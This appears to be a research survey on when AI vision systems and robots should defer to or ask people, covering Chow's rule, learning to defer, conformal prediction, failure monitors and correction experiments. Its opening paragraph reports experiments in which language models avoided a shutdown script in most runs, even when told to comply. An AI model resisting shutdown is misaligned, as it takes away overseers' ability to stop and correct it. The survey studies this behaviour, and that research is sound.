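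Shutdown tests show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on how an order is worded, which the off-switch game does not model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of questions and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply, by requesting the next task. These results may reflect how the models interpreted their instructions more than any incentive to stay on.

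The theory is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Whether the kitchen robot should ask depends on how often its confident readings are wrong and how often the human blocks a good pour. A tester could count both, though the first would take many trials. The robot should ask if more than 0.4 percent of its confident readings are wrong, and it believes that 0.1 percent are. In 1,000 pours, the expected number of errors would be four at the first rate and one at the second, and random variation could easily obscure that difference.

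## Rules for deciding when to ask a person, and tests of them on vision systems

The robot in the off-switch game waits for a person if it estimates that waiting is better than acting. Decades earlier, engineers who built machines to read printed characters had a similar choice between accepting the machine's reading and passing the character to a clerk. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for making this choice and published its best-known form in 1970. Most systems that flag their own doubtful outputs still start from his rule, which works only if the system has an accurate estimate of its chance of error.

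### Chow's rule and the price of overconfidence

Write p for the probability that the system's answer is right, L for the cost of an error and c for the cost of asking. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average and asking costs c, so asking is cheaper when

(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

If an error counts as a loss of 100 and asking a person to check counts as a loss of 5, the system should ask whenever its confidence is below 95 percent. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state this rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* with the loss from an error set to 1 and the loss from asking set to c, so the system answers only if it is at least 1 − c confident.

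This version assumes that the person is always right. If the person misreads a fraction e of the images, the expected loss from asking is c + eL, and the threshold becomes 1 − e − c/L. An error rate of 3 percent lowers the threshold from 95 to 92 percent.

Suppose a vision system reports 97 percent confidence on each of 1,000 images but gets only 850 right. At that confidence, the expected loss from accepting an answer is 3, less than the loss of 5 from having a person check it, so the system never asks for a check. Its 150 errors produce a loss of 15,000, while checking every image would have limited the loss to 5,000. The opposite mistake leads to a much smaller unnecessary loss. A system that reports 85 percent confidence but is right 97 percent of the time asks for a check on every image, which adds a loss of 5,000 to avoid errors that would have totaled 3,000.

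An operator who discovers the overconfidence can recalibrate the system so that it reports 85 percent on these images and asks about all 1,000. That cuts the cost to 5,000, but a person has to look at 850 correct answers to find the 150 wrong ones. Better discrimination would save more, but recalibration alone can't provide it. If a signal picked out 300 images containing 143 of the errors, checking those images would cost 1,500 and the seven remaining errors would cost 700, for a total of 2,200.

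### Allowing for the person's mistakes

People find some images harder than others, so a single figure for the checker's accuracy is a rough approximation. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer even when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues call their alternative "learning to defer", and prove that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every image.

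Mozannar and Sontag derive the best rule for when all errors are equally bad and asking a person carries no penalty. The system should defer if the person is at least as likely to be right about the image as the system's most probable label is. A system that is 70 percent confident about a lesion should therefore answer if the doctor is right about such lesions 60 percent of the time, while one that is 90 percent confident should defer to a doctor who is right 98 percent of the time.

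A system can be trained to decide when to ask an expert by adding a "defer" output to the ordinary labels. Each training image comes with the true label and the expert's label. Training always pushes up the output for the true label, and it also pushes up "defer" if the expert was right. If p is the true probability of a label and h is the expert's chance of being right, the ideal outputs are p/(1 + h) for that label and h/(1 + h) for "defer". Choosing the largest output then means deferring when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label. Training the label and "defer" outputs together also lets a small model use its limited capacity on images where the expert is weak, rather than on those it will hand over anyway.

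The expert's accuracy can be calculated from the "defer" output d as d/(1 − d), but the result exceeds 100 percent whenever d is above one half. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) avoid this problem by using a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and for deferral, so that each output is a valid probability. According to the University of Amsterdam, where they did the work, they tested the method on skin lesions, hate speech and images of galaxies. For the lesions, they had tens of thousands of images with the true diagnosis as well as doctors' labels, and Verma reports that the system was very good at predicting the doctors' errors.

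Learning to defer can therefore catch a perceptual weakness that shows up in the training data, such as the unpigmented melanomas. It helps less with a new kind of misreading, because the system estimates its own accuracy and the doctor's from the same representation of the image. If it mistakes a rare cancer for a harmless mole, it will overestimate its own accuracy and estimate the doctor's as if she were looking at a mole.

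### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, treats the system's probabilities as scores, without assuming they are accurate, and sets a threshold based on the system's record on images with known labels. The output is the set of labels whose scores meet the threshold. Some robot planners act if the set contains exactly one label and ask a person otherwise.

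Here is the procedure for a system that names kitchen objects, with nine calibration images and a target of 80 percent:

1. For each calibration image, subtract the probability the system gave to the true label from 1. Say the nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
2. Multiply the target by the number of images plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.60.
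3. For a new image, keep every label that would score 0.60 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 40 percent.

If the system gives "cup" 97 percent, the set is {cup} and the robot acts. If it gives "cup" 55 percent and "bowl" 42 percent, the set is {cup, bowl} and the robot asks. If no label reaches 40 percent, the set is empty, which is also a reason to ask.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new image resembles the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls among the lowest eight with a probability of 80 percent, and in that case the set includes the true label. Ties can only raise this figure. In general, for a target of 1 − α,

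P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image was equally likely. The probability is an average over random draws of all these images. This guarantee holds even for a poor vision system, although the prediction sets may then be too large to be useful.

The guarantee applies to the average over all images, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of image. If the target is 90 percent and a tenth of the images come from night driving, the guarantee is met when the sets contain the true label for 96 percent of daytime images and only 36 percent of night images. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases in which the robot acts alone. If 500 out of 1,000 images produce a single label, all 100 permitted failures could be among them, and the robot would then be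 wrong in 20 percent of the cases where it did not ask.

Steam on the camera would remove the guarantee, because the new scores would no longer be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The procedure does not detect this change, so it can still produce a single wrong label, which is a silent error.

*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower limit on the probability that a wrong answer will be rejected, which is closer to the guarantee that flagging errors requires. The method adds a separate "corrector" that accepts or rejects the classifier's answers, using a threshold set from recorded errors. If there are 100 recorded errors for a label and the threshold catches 90 of them, the paper's formula gives a probability of at least 73 percent that the corrector will catch a new error.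 With 1,000 recorded errors and the same catch rate, the minimum is 84 percent. A separate bound limits how many correct answers the corrector rejects. Both bounds assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran the classic test of calibration under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Among other tests, they gave image classifiers pictures with increasing blur, noise and other damage. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on undamaged images, worked well on similar images but much less well on damaged ones. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, stayed the best calibrated, though their calibration also got worse.

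A vision system can get worse at its task in a new hospital and still report roughly the right average confidence. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues trained networks to classify ovarian tumours from a collection of 17,119 ultrasound images of 3,652 patients at 20 centres. When they tested a standard network on two hospitals left out of training, its F1 score, which combines missed tumours and false alarms, fell from 0.79 to 0.72, but its expected calibration error changed little, from 0.047 to 0.039. The calibration error rose from 0.027 to 0.037 for an ensemble, and from 0.043 to 0.070 for a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Two hospitals are a small sample.

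Konuk and colleagues also measured how many cases a network should refer. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the examinations, about 14 for each, so the researchers could calculate what the combined error rate would have been if doctors had decided the network's least certain cases. As the network referred more cases, this rate fell at first, because doctors did better than the network on the least certain ones. It then rose, because the network did better than the doctors on the cases it referred next.

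The best share of cases to refer to doctors varied widely with the method for estimating certainty. For cases from familiar hospitals, the F1 score peaked at 5 percent referred for a temperature-scaled network and at 40 percent for a set of networks trained to differ from one another. The best share was larger at unfamiliar hospitals and with unfamiliar scanners. On images from new scanners, combining the network with doctors still improved F1 by about 4 percent over either alone and took 75 percent less of the doctors' time.

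These figures are the best points on the curves, picked with the full curves in view. A hospital has to choose its threshold beforehand, and Konuk and colleagues warn that one chosen on familiar images may not work on unfamiliar ones. To find a better threshold, the hospital would need labelled cases from its own patients and scanners. The doctors also assessed the cases without knowing which were difficult for a network, and knowing might have changed how they read them.

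### Images that divide people

A referral rule would be easier to trust if networks were uncertain about the same images as people. Mendes and colleagues measured the correlation between networks' uncertainty and people's, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The best of six methods reached 0.24 on small photographs of animals and vehicles and 0.35 on noisy photographs of everyday objects. On a third collection, the correlation was close to zero. Training a network on the spread of people's answers, instead of a single label per image, raised the first two correlations to 0.34 and 0.47.

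Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, repeated the comparison with eight networks. On 5,044 of 10,000 small photographs, all eight gave the same answer while at least one of about 50 people disagreed with the others. Singh and Pakrashi call these cases a critical failure, because people would want an expert to look and the networks' agreement hides the ambiguity.

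But most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of those 5,044 images. Sending all 5,044 to a person would mean about 630 checks for every error found. The networks did worse on facial expressions. They agreed on 1,195 images that divided people, and most of the networks were wrong on 103 of those. Even there, "wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of at most ten human raters, and an expression may have no single right reading. A weak correlation with human doubt is therefore poor evidence that a network makes many silent errors.

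### Moderating text and video

Chow's rule can also show that asking is not worth the money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a referral system for content moderation, built at the company Zefr with researchers at the Technion and Reichman University. A language model judges whether a post breaks a policy, answering "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A simple statistical model then predicts whether that answer is correct, based on the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and its use of the two "inconclusive" options.

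On English text, this predictor separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the language model. On short videos in 12 languages, the range was 0.66 to 0.89, and a measure based on token probabilities alone did better for six of the nine models, though sometimes only slightly. Moderation errors can come from misapplying a policy as well as from misreading a video, so these figures only indirectly measure how well the predictor flags perceptual errors. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones.

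Bachar and colleagues estimated that a human review costs about 64 percent as much as a missed error. Under Chow's rule, a system should then ask a person only if its answer is more than 64 percent likely to be wrong. For GPT-4o-mini on text, they report that the system cut costs from $127 with no reviews to $38, while a threshold on the raw token probabilities increased them to $138.

The saving is much smaller than it looks, because the formula credits each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the cost of missed errors, then subtracts the same amount from the cost of review. The published scores imply that the 148 answers sent for review included 105 of the 150 errors. If each error is counted once, the 45 missed errors cost about $38 and the reviews about $80, for a total of $118.

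On video, the same language model's 80 referrals caught about 38 of 45 errors, but fewer than half of the referrals were errors. By the corrected count, the total cost is therefore about $54, compared with $42 for never asking. The referrals would save money if a review cost less than about 47 percent of what an error costs. In medicine or driving, where an error can cost far more than a review, much less accurate referrals could be worth making.

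### Separate detectors of perceptual failure

If a network's confidence comes from the same process as its reading, one fault can make both wrong. Roboticists have tried to avoid this by training a second model to predict when the first will fail, an approach they call introspective perception. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) tested it on a small drone that flew through a forest with a single forward-facing camera. The drone's vision system estimated the distance to each obstacle and then judged which of 78 possible paths were clear.

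To train the second model, the researchers also mounted a pair of cameras that measured distance more reliably. The training target was the fraction of paths the vision system had classified correctly. The second model learned to predict failure from the forward camera's images and the motion between them. When it predicted a failure, the drone moved sideways or vertically for three seconds to get a better view. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in.

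The second model predicted errors better than the vision system's own uncertainty did. Daftry and colleagues explain that a model can recognise a difficult image without knowing the right answer. During flights, the second model flagged overexposed images, sharp rotations and open ground, which it had not seen in training. A camera image shows these conditions fairly plainly, but neither model could detect a thin branch that leaves no trace in the image.

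Later work made the predictions more local and the predictors easier to train. Crashes are too rare to learn from directly, so *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) first predicts perception errors and then estimates how likely they are to make the robot fail. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) collects such errors where the robot operates. It also compares the approach with ensembles and with randomly switching off parts of a network, both of which predicted almost no failures without recalibration.

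Missed objects are a harder test because an object detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it detects, so a missed pedestrian gets no score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to predict such misses in a system that detects road users by laser. They used 6,019 moments from 50 minutes of driving, and in 918 of them the detector had missed at least one road user in the area ahead. The detector's highest confidence score predicted these misses slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44, where chance is 0.5. Crowded scenes probably explain this, since they contain more objects to miss and more that are easy to detect.

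The monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues reads the detector's internal activations over four successive moments and reaches an AUROC of 0.70. To catch 95 percent of the moments when the detector misses something, it would raise about 3,900 false alarms, more than one for every second of driving. To catch half, it would still raise about 1,200. A human supervisor could not check alarms at either rate, and Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as one signal among several. The detector's early and middle layers were more informative than its final ones, which fits the idea that later processing discards evidence of the error.

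This monitor takes all its information from the detector, so it cannot flag an object that the detector did not register at all. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, added DINO, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. Their monitor checks whether the detector has missed any person in a picture. It compares DINO's representation of the picture with the detector's and raises an alarm if the two do not match.

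On ordinary photographs, the method's AUROC was 0.93. Zimmermann and colleagues set it to reject 5 percent of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. In the pictures it accepted, the detector had found 84.5 percent of the people, compared with 64.3 percent in all pictures. Using either model's representation alone worked less well, so the second model contributed information that the detector lacked.

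The benefit shrank on sketches, cartoons, tattoos, bad weather and other unfamiliar pictures. The AUROC was still 0.80, but with the same threshold the detector found only 34.2 percent of the people in accepted pictures, up from 29.1 percent without the monitor. For bad weather alone, the figure rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both familiar and new kinds of picture, but its own results contradict this. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the monitor to raise an alarm by default on unfamiliar input, yet it accepted many pictures in which the detector had missed people.

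### How independent a second detector can be

A monitor catches fewer errors when it shares faults with the vision system it checks. Suppose the system misses 10 percent of pedestrians and the monitor catches 90 percent of those misses, so only 1 percent of pedestrians go unnoticed. Now suppose half of the misses come from a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare in a shared camera. Even if the monitor still catches 90 percent of the other half, 5.5 percent of pedestrians go unnoticed, and improving its software cannot bring that below 5 percent.

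Tests on familiar images can make the monitor look more independent than it is. The forest drone's monitor had its own network but used the same camera. DINO was trained differently from the detector but received the same picture. A separate model can recover evidence that the first one discarded, and the results on ordinary photographs suggest that it often does, but only if the sensor recorded that evidence.

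Another viewpoint or sensor can help with that. *IVOA* (2019) describes earlier work that compared the objects detected by a left and a right camera and treated disagreement as a sign of failure. The drone did something similar with one camera by moving to a new position. Two cameras in the same fog can still miss the same pedestrian. Yatbaz and colleagues also note that sensors installed only for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production vehicles.

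Whether a monitor catches an error also depends on the type of fault. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a monitor of sensor data and system health may raise no alarm when a robot grasps the wrong cup, because every component is working normally. A monitor trained on past perceptual errors could catch that mistake if its training data included similar ones, but a person or a better instrument must first have identified those errors. The drone's paired cameras did this automatically for distances. For a mislabelled cup or a misread scan, a person usually has to recheck an answer that nobody had flagged.

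## Robot experiments on accepting corrections and asking for help

A person who sees a robot arm about to make a mistake can push it onto a better path. The robot then has to work out what the push meant and how much to change its behaviour. In some experiments, the robot's uncertainty determines how much it learns from the push. In others, the robot estimates when it is likely to fail and asks for help before anyone has to step in. These experiments are the most direct tests of the idea behind the off-switch game, but several assume that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly.

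### Uncertainty as a learning rate

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, consider a robot arm that carries coffee and does not know whether its owner minds it passing over her laptop or across her table. As in the game Milli and colleagues analyzed, the robot has to infer how much weight she gives to each feature of a path, such as its closeness to the laptop. When she pushes the arm, the robot compares the old and new paths and raises the weights of the features that increased. Earlier methods changed the weights by a fixed fraction of the difference. Losey and O'Malley used a Kalman filter, a standard way of updating an estimate from noisy measurements, which makes the fraction depend on how uncertain the robot's estimate of the weights is.

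In the simplest case, with one weight that changes its feature one for one, the fraction is

K = P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the robot's estimate and N is the variance of the noise in her corrections. If both are 1, the estimate moves by half of the difference. If P is only 0.01, it moves by about 1 percent, so the same push has one-fiftieth of the effect.

After the push, the variance falls to (1 − K)P. This formula does not include the push itself, so a correction that contradicts the robot's estimate reduces its uncertainty as much as one that agrees with it. Because the robot can calculate its future uncertainty before anyone touches it, Losey and O'Malley have it choose the scenes in which it would learn most from a correction. But the formula also means that no correction, however surprising, can increase the robot's uncertainty.

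They tested the filter on simulated users in 48 scenes. Each user corrected only the worst point on the robot's path. The filter learned the preferences faster than a fixed fraction did, and choosing the scenes helped most when the robot had a good estimate of one preference but not the other. In both simulations, however, the robot's uncertainty matched its error from the start. It was off by 0.1 where its variance was 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) and off by 1 where its variance was 1. Neither simulation included a robot that was confident but wrong, which would have discounted the corrections it most needed.

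### Pushes that the robot cannot explain

The filter also assumes that the robot tracks everything the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot question this assumption at every push:

1. The robot works out how the push changed each feature it tracks.
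2. It finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect.
3. It compares the two. If u is the actual push and u* the smallest one, its confidence that it understands the push is β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k and λ are constants.
4. It converts β into a probability that the push concerned a feature it tracks. For this it uses recorded pushes from 12 people whose aims the researchers knew.
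5. It scales the change in its weights by how likely it is that its features explain the push.

Suppose the robot tracks only its height above the table. Someone pushes its arm almost straight down with a strength of 10, when a push of 9.5 straight down would have lowered it just as much. The difference in step 3 is 10² − 9.5², or about 10. If the person instead pushes sideways with the same strength, and this lowers the arm only as much as a downward push of 1 would, the difference is 10² − 1², or 99. The robot's confidence is then about a tenth of what it was in the first case, so it learns much less.

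Twelve people then corrected a real arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot tracked the feature they were correcting, the new method did about as well as one that learned fully from every push. In the other half, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour because it did not spoil what was already right. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes. The method did not teach the robot the missing feature, though, so the robot could not learn to hold the cup upright.

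The robot could also mistake one feature for another. In a separate test, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot tracked its efficiency and its distances from the table and a laptop, but not its distance from the person. From one starting position, it correctly found that nothing it tracked could explain the paths. From another, some of the paths also kept clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were steering it away from the laptop.

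In their experiments, the robot always had the exact positions of the objects and the person, but their formula implies what would happen if it did not. Suppose a wine glass stands to the left of the arm's path and someone pushes the arm to the right to protect the glass. The robot tracks its distance from glasses and its height above the table.

| What the robot perceives | How the formula treats the push | What the robot learns |
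|---|---|---|
| The glass on the left, where it is | An efficient way to move away from a glass | To keep further from glasses |
| No glass | A wasteful way to change its height | Almost nothing |
| The glass on the right | An efficient way to approach a glass | To worry less about glasses |

If the robot has failed to detect the glass, discounting the push keeps it from learning something false about height. But the push is also its only evidence of the error. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working close to a person might dismiss corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task, which in this case could break the glass.

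Discounting gives no protection if the robot has misperceived which side the glass is on. The formula measures how efficiently the person achieved a change, and a push straight towards the glass's supposed position is very efficient. The robot would therefore learn, with high confidence, the opposite of what the person meant.

### Asking for what is missing

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a robot that asks a person to teach it a new feature when its confidence in its explanation of a push falls below a threshold. To teach it about a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop, moves it away until the distance feels right, and repeats this from other heights and directions. The value of the new feature should fall steadily along each of these "feature traces", so every pair of positions in a trace can serve as a training example.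 The average trace has 39 positions, which yields 741 pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot then adds the feature to its list and returns to the original push, which it can now explain.

On a real robot arm, this method recovered preferences more accurately than learning from full demonstrations, although the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features on a simulated arm, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. But Bobu and colleagues had told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether someone who has just grabbed a robot's arm can work out which feature the robot is missing.

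The method suits a robot that sees the laptop but doesn't know that it matters. It is less useful when the robot has not seen the object. The network learned from 27 coordinates for the arm's joints and the objects, which would not include the position of a glass the robot had missed. At best, the traces could teach the robot to avoid a spot on the table, which would stop working as soon as someone moved the glass. Bobu and colleagues leave learning from images to future work.

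Moving an object can correct a robot more clearly than pushing its arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a single push changes many features at once. In its method, the person rearranges the scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction. This might also draw the robot's attention to something it had overlooked, if its camera registers the change.

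A robot can also say what it is unsure about before anyone corrects it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If people always keep a cup upright but carry it past a laptop at many different distances, the distance may not matter to them, or they may not have been paying attention to it. So the robot says it is uncertain about the distance and asks for more demonstrations.

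Twelve people tried this on a real arm. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved what it learned by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best. The result got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it would do. The effects are small, but they suggest that a request for help works better when it identifies the problem. Merker and colleagues arranged for the robot always to name the right feature, but a robot that has misread the scene may direct people's attention to the wrong thing.

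### Deciding when to ask

A person supervising several robots cannot watch them all at once, so the robots have to decide when to ask for help. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained robots to imitate a supervisor and to hand her control in novel or risky situations. The robot treats a situation as novel when several versions of its control program, trained on different samples of her demonstrations, propose different actions. It treats a situation as risky when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. For example, moving a fork towards someone's mouth may be familiar but still leave little room for error. The robot takes back control once its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its estimated risk is low.

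The supervisor chooses how often the robot may interrupt her. If she is willing to be called at 1 percent of time steps, the robot sets each threshold so that only 1 percent of the situations it has already encountered would exceed it. With a person available to help, the robots succeeded every time at inserting a simulated peg and at routing a real cable using camera images. Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task of their own. With this method, the people did 58 percent better at their own task than with the next best method, and the robots did 80 percent better at theirs.

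The budget limits how often the robot asks for human attention, but it does not measure how often the robot is wrong. In familiar conditions, each test triggers about 1 percent of the time, whether the robot fails on 1 percent of its attempts or 50 percent. The novelty test can also miss errors that all the programs share, such as when glare on a cable leads them all to propose the same wrong move.

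Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use errors to set the threshold instead. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's next step. If the instruction is to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the model lists up to four possible actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each option. The system then narrows the list using conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 scenarios with known answers. If more than one option remains, a person chooses. For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step.

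KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10 to 24 percent less help than the methods it was compared with. The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration ones and the person always answers correctly. The result also depends on the planner's text description of the scene, which comes from an object detector or from a list known to be correct. If the detector reports only one of the two bowls, the instruction no longer looks ambiguous.

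Calibration can take such misreadings into account if the calibration scenes include them and someone labels the right action by looking at the real objects, but the robot may still ask for help too rarely or too often. Suppose the target is 85 percent and the planner gives the right option a probability of 1 percent whenever the detector has misread the scene. If the detector misreads 10 percent of the scenes, these errors fit within the 15 percent allowance, so the robot can meet its target without asking about any of them. If it misreads 20 percent, the system must keep every option with a probability of at least 1 percent to reach the target. The robot then asks whenever more than one option meets that threshold, which could be nearly always.

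### An overconfident judge

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. In their system, a control program proposes ten sequences of movements, and a model predicts what the camera would see after each one. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, and another judges which description, if any, fits the instruction.

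On its own, the judge was overconfident and often chose an action when it should have asked or rejected every option. If someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of her dominant hand, and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, the judge tends to approve that hole without accounting for the chance that she is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues had it first list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the options under each one. If it gives a 10 percent chance that she is left-handed, "none of the above" also gets about 10 percent. Asking the judge to reason step by step worked less well, because it then treated almost every request as ambiguous.

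Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into one of three responses. The robot acts if a single proposal remains and asks a question if several options remain. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and later trains on what that person did. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes.

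| Share of attempts that succeeded | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous instruction | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control program alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| With an uncalibrated judge | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| With a calibrated judge that asks questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| After training on human help | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

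Most of the improvement on clear instructions came from simply having a judge. Calibration and questions mattered more for ambiguous instructions, where they added 15 percentage points on both tasks. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gain is three successes per task.

The robot also needed less physical help than two alternatives. On the cup task, people controlled it for 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16 percent when disagreement between control programs triggered a request for help. On the block task, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 percent. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single time step, so interruptions add little to these figures.

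The trained system met the 85 percent target on the cup task but averaged only 72.5 percent on the block task, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects. Their guarantee assumes that the predicted images and the descriptions of them are correct. If the prediction shows the block sliding into the hole when it would actually jam, even a well-calibrated judge will approve the action. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a newer model might be less overconfident, but it would still be judging the same faulty prediction.

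### When people do not correct the robot

Robots that learn from corrections often treat the absence of a correction as approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed it when they thought it was going wrong. Without correction, the arm would have failed in 25 percent of attempts for half the participants and 75 percent for the other half. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

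In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people failed to correct 11.3 percent of the worse robot's failures but only 2.8 percent of the better one's. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss more of its failures. People also pushed the better robot more often when nothing was wrong, in 9.8 percent of its successful attempts compared with 2.0 percent of the worse one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt.

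The chance that an attempt people left alone was a failure depends on these rates and on how often the robot fails. The worse robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. On average, people left alone about 5.4 of those 48 and 15.7 of the 16 successes, so about 26 percent of the attempts they left alone were failures. For the better robot, the same calculation gives about 1 percent.

The paper reports very different figures, 4.1 percent for the worse robot and 7.1 percent for the better one, and concludes that silence is less trustworthy when the robot is good. These figures are inconsistent with the paper's miss rates. The miss rates are more credible because, combined with the rates of unnecessary pushes, they imply about 1,900 corrections, close to the 1,950 the study recorded.

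If a robot with poor perception assumes it perceives as well as the better robot, it will treat an uncorrected attempt as 99 percent likely to be right when the true figure is 74 percent. It will then learn from uncorrected failures as if they were successes.

People also corrected the worse robot later. When the arms took direct paths, people typically stopped the better one with 14 percent of its path left and the worse one with less than 5 percent left. That was early enough when the robot was handling a wooden shape, but a car might need to be corrected sooner. The failures were easy to see, since the arm was heading for a hole of the wrong colour or for no hole at all, and the participants had nothing else to watch. By contrast, a robot that has misread the label on a bottle may move exactly as it would if it had read the label correctly.

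### From tabletops to cluttered rooms

The robot in the cup task had only two bins to choose from, so one question was enough to find out what the person wanted. In a kitchen with dozens of containers, more options would be plausible and the robot would learn less from each question. Calibration would also be harder. Yuan and colleagues calibrated with 80 labelled examples for each task, and Ren and colleagues with 400 scenarios. A household robot would need examples that resembled the home it worked in and included misreadings about as often as they occur there.

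Adding features to the robot's model would leave fewer objects and preferences out, but it would also make misunderstandings harder to detect, because almost any push would seem to fit some feature. If each irrelevant feature had an independent 5 percent chance of seeming to explain a push, a robot that tracked three of them would find a false explanation 14 percent of the time, and a robot that tracked fifty would find one 92 percent of the time. In their study of unexplained pushes, Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and conclude that a robot with many features would need many varied corrections before it could tell that its model was wrong.

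Researchers could study perceptual errors with the same arms and tables by deleting one object from the robot's record of the scene, or shifting it by 20 centimetres, and leaving everything else correct. They could then count how often the robot asks for help and how often it gives way to a push, and record what it does on the next attempt. Shifting the object would be the most important test, because a robot that discounts unexplained pushes should then confidently learn the wrong lesson.

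## Benchmarks of whether large models know when they have misread an image

Large general-purpose models chose the actions in several of the recent robot experiments, and a household robot would probably use one to interpret the scene as well. How useful its requests for help are would then depend on how often the model misreads an image and whether its confidence drops when it does. Most benchmarks measure only accuracy, though a few from 2026 also score confidence.

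### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants.

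Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The five best models also succeeded at least once in every family, so they seldom lacked a skill altogether. This is fairly encouraging for flagging, because asking again can expose an error that comes and goes.

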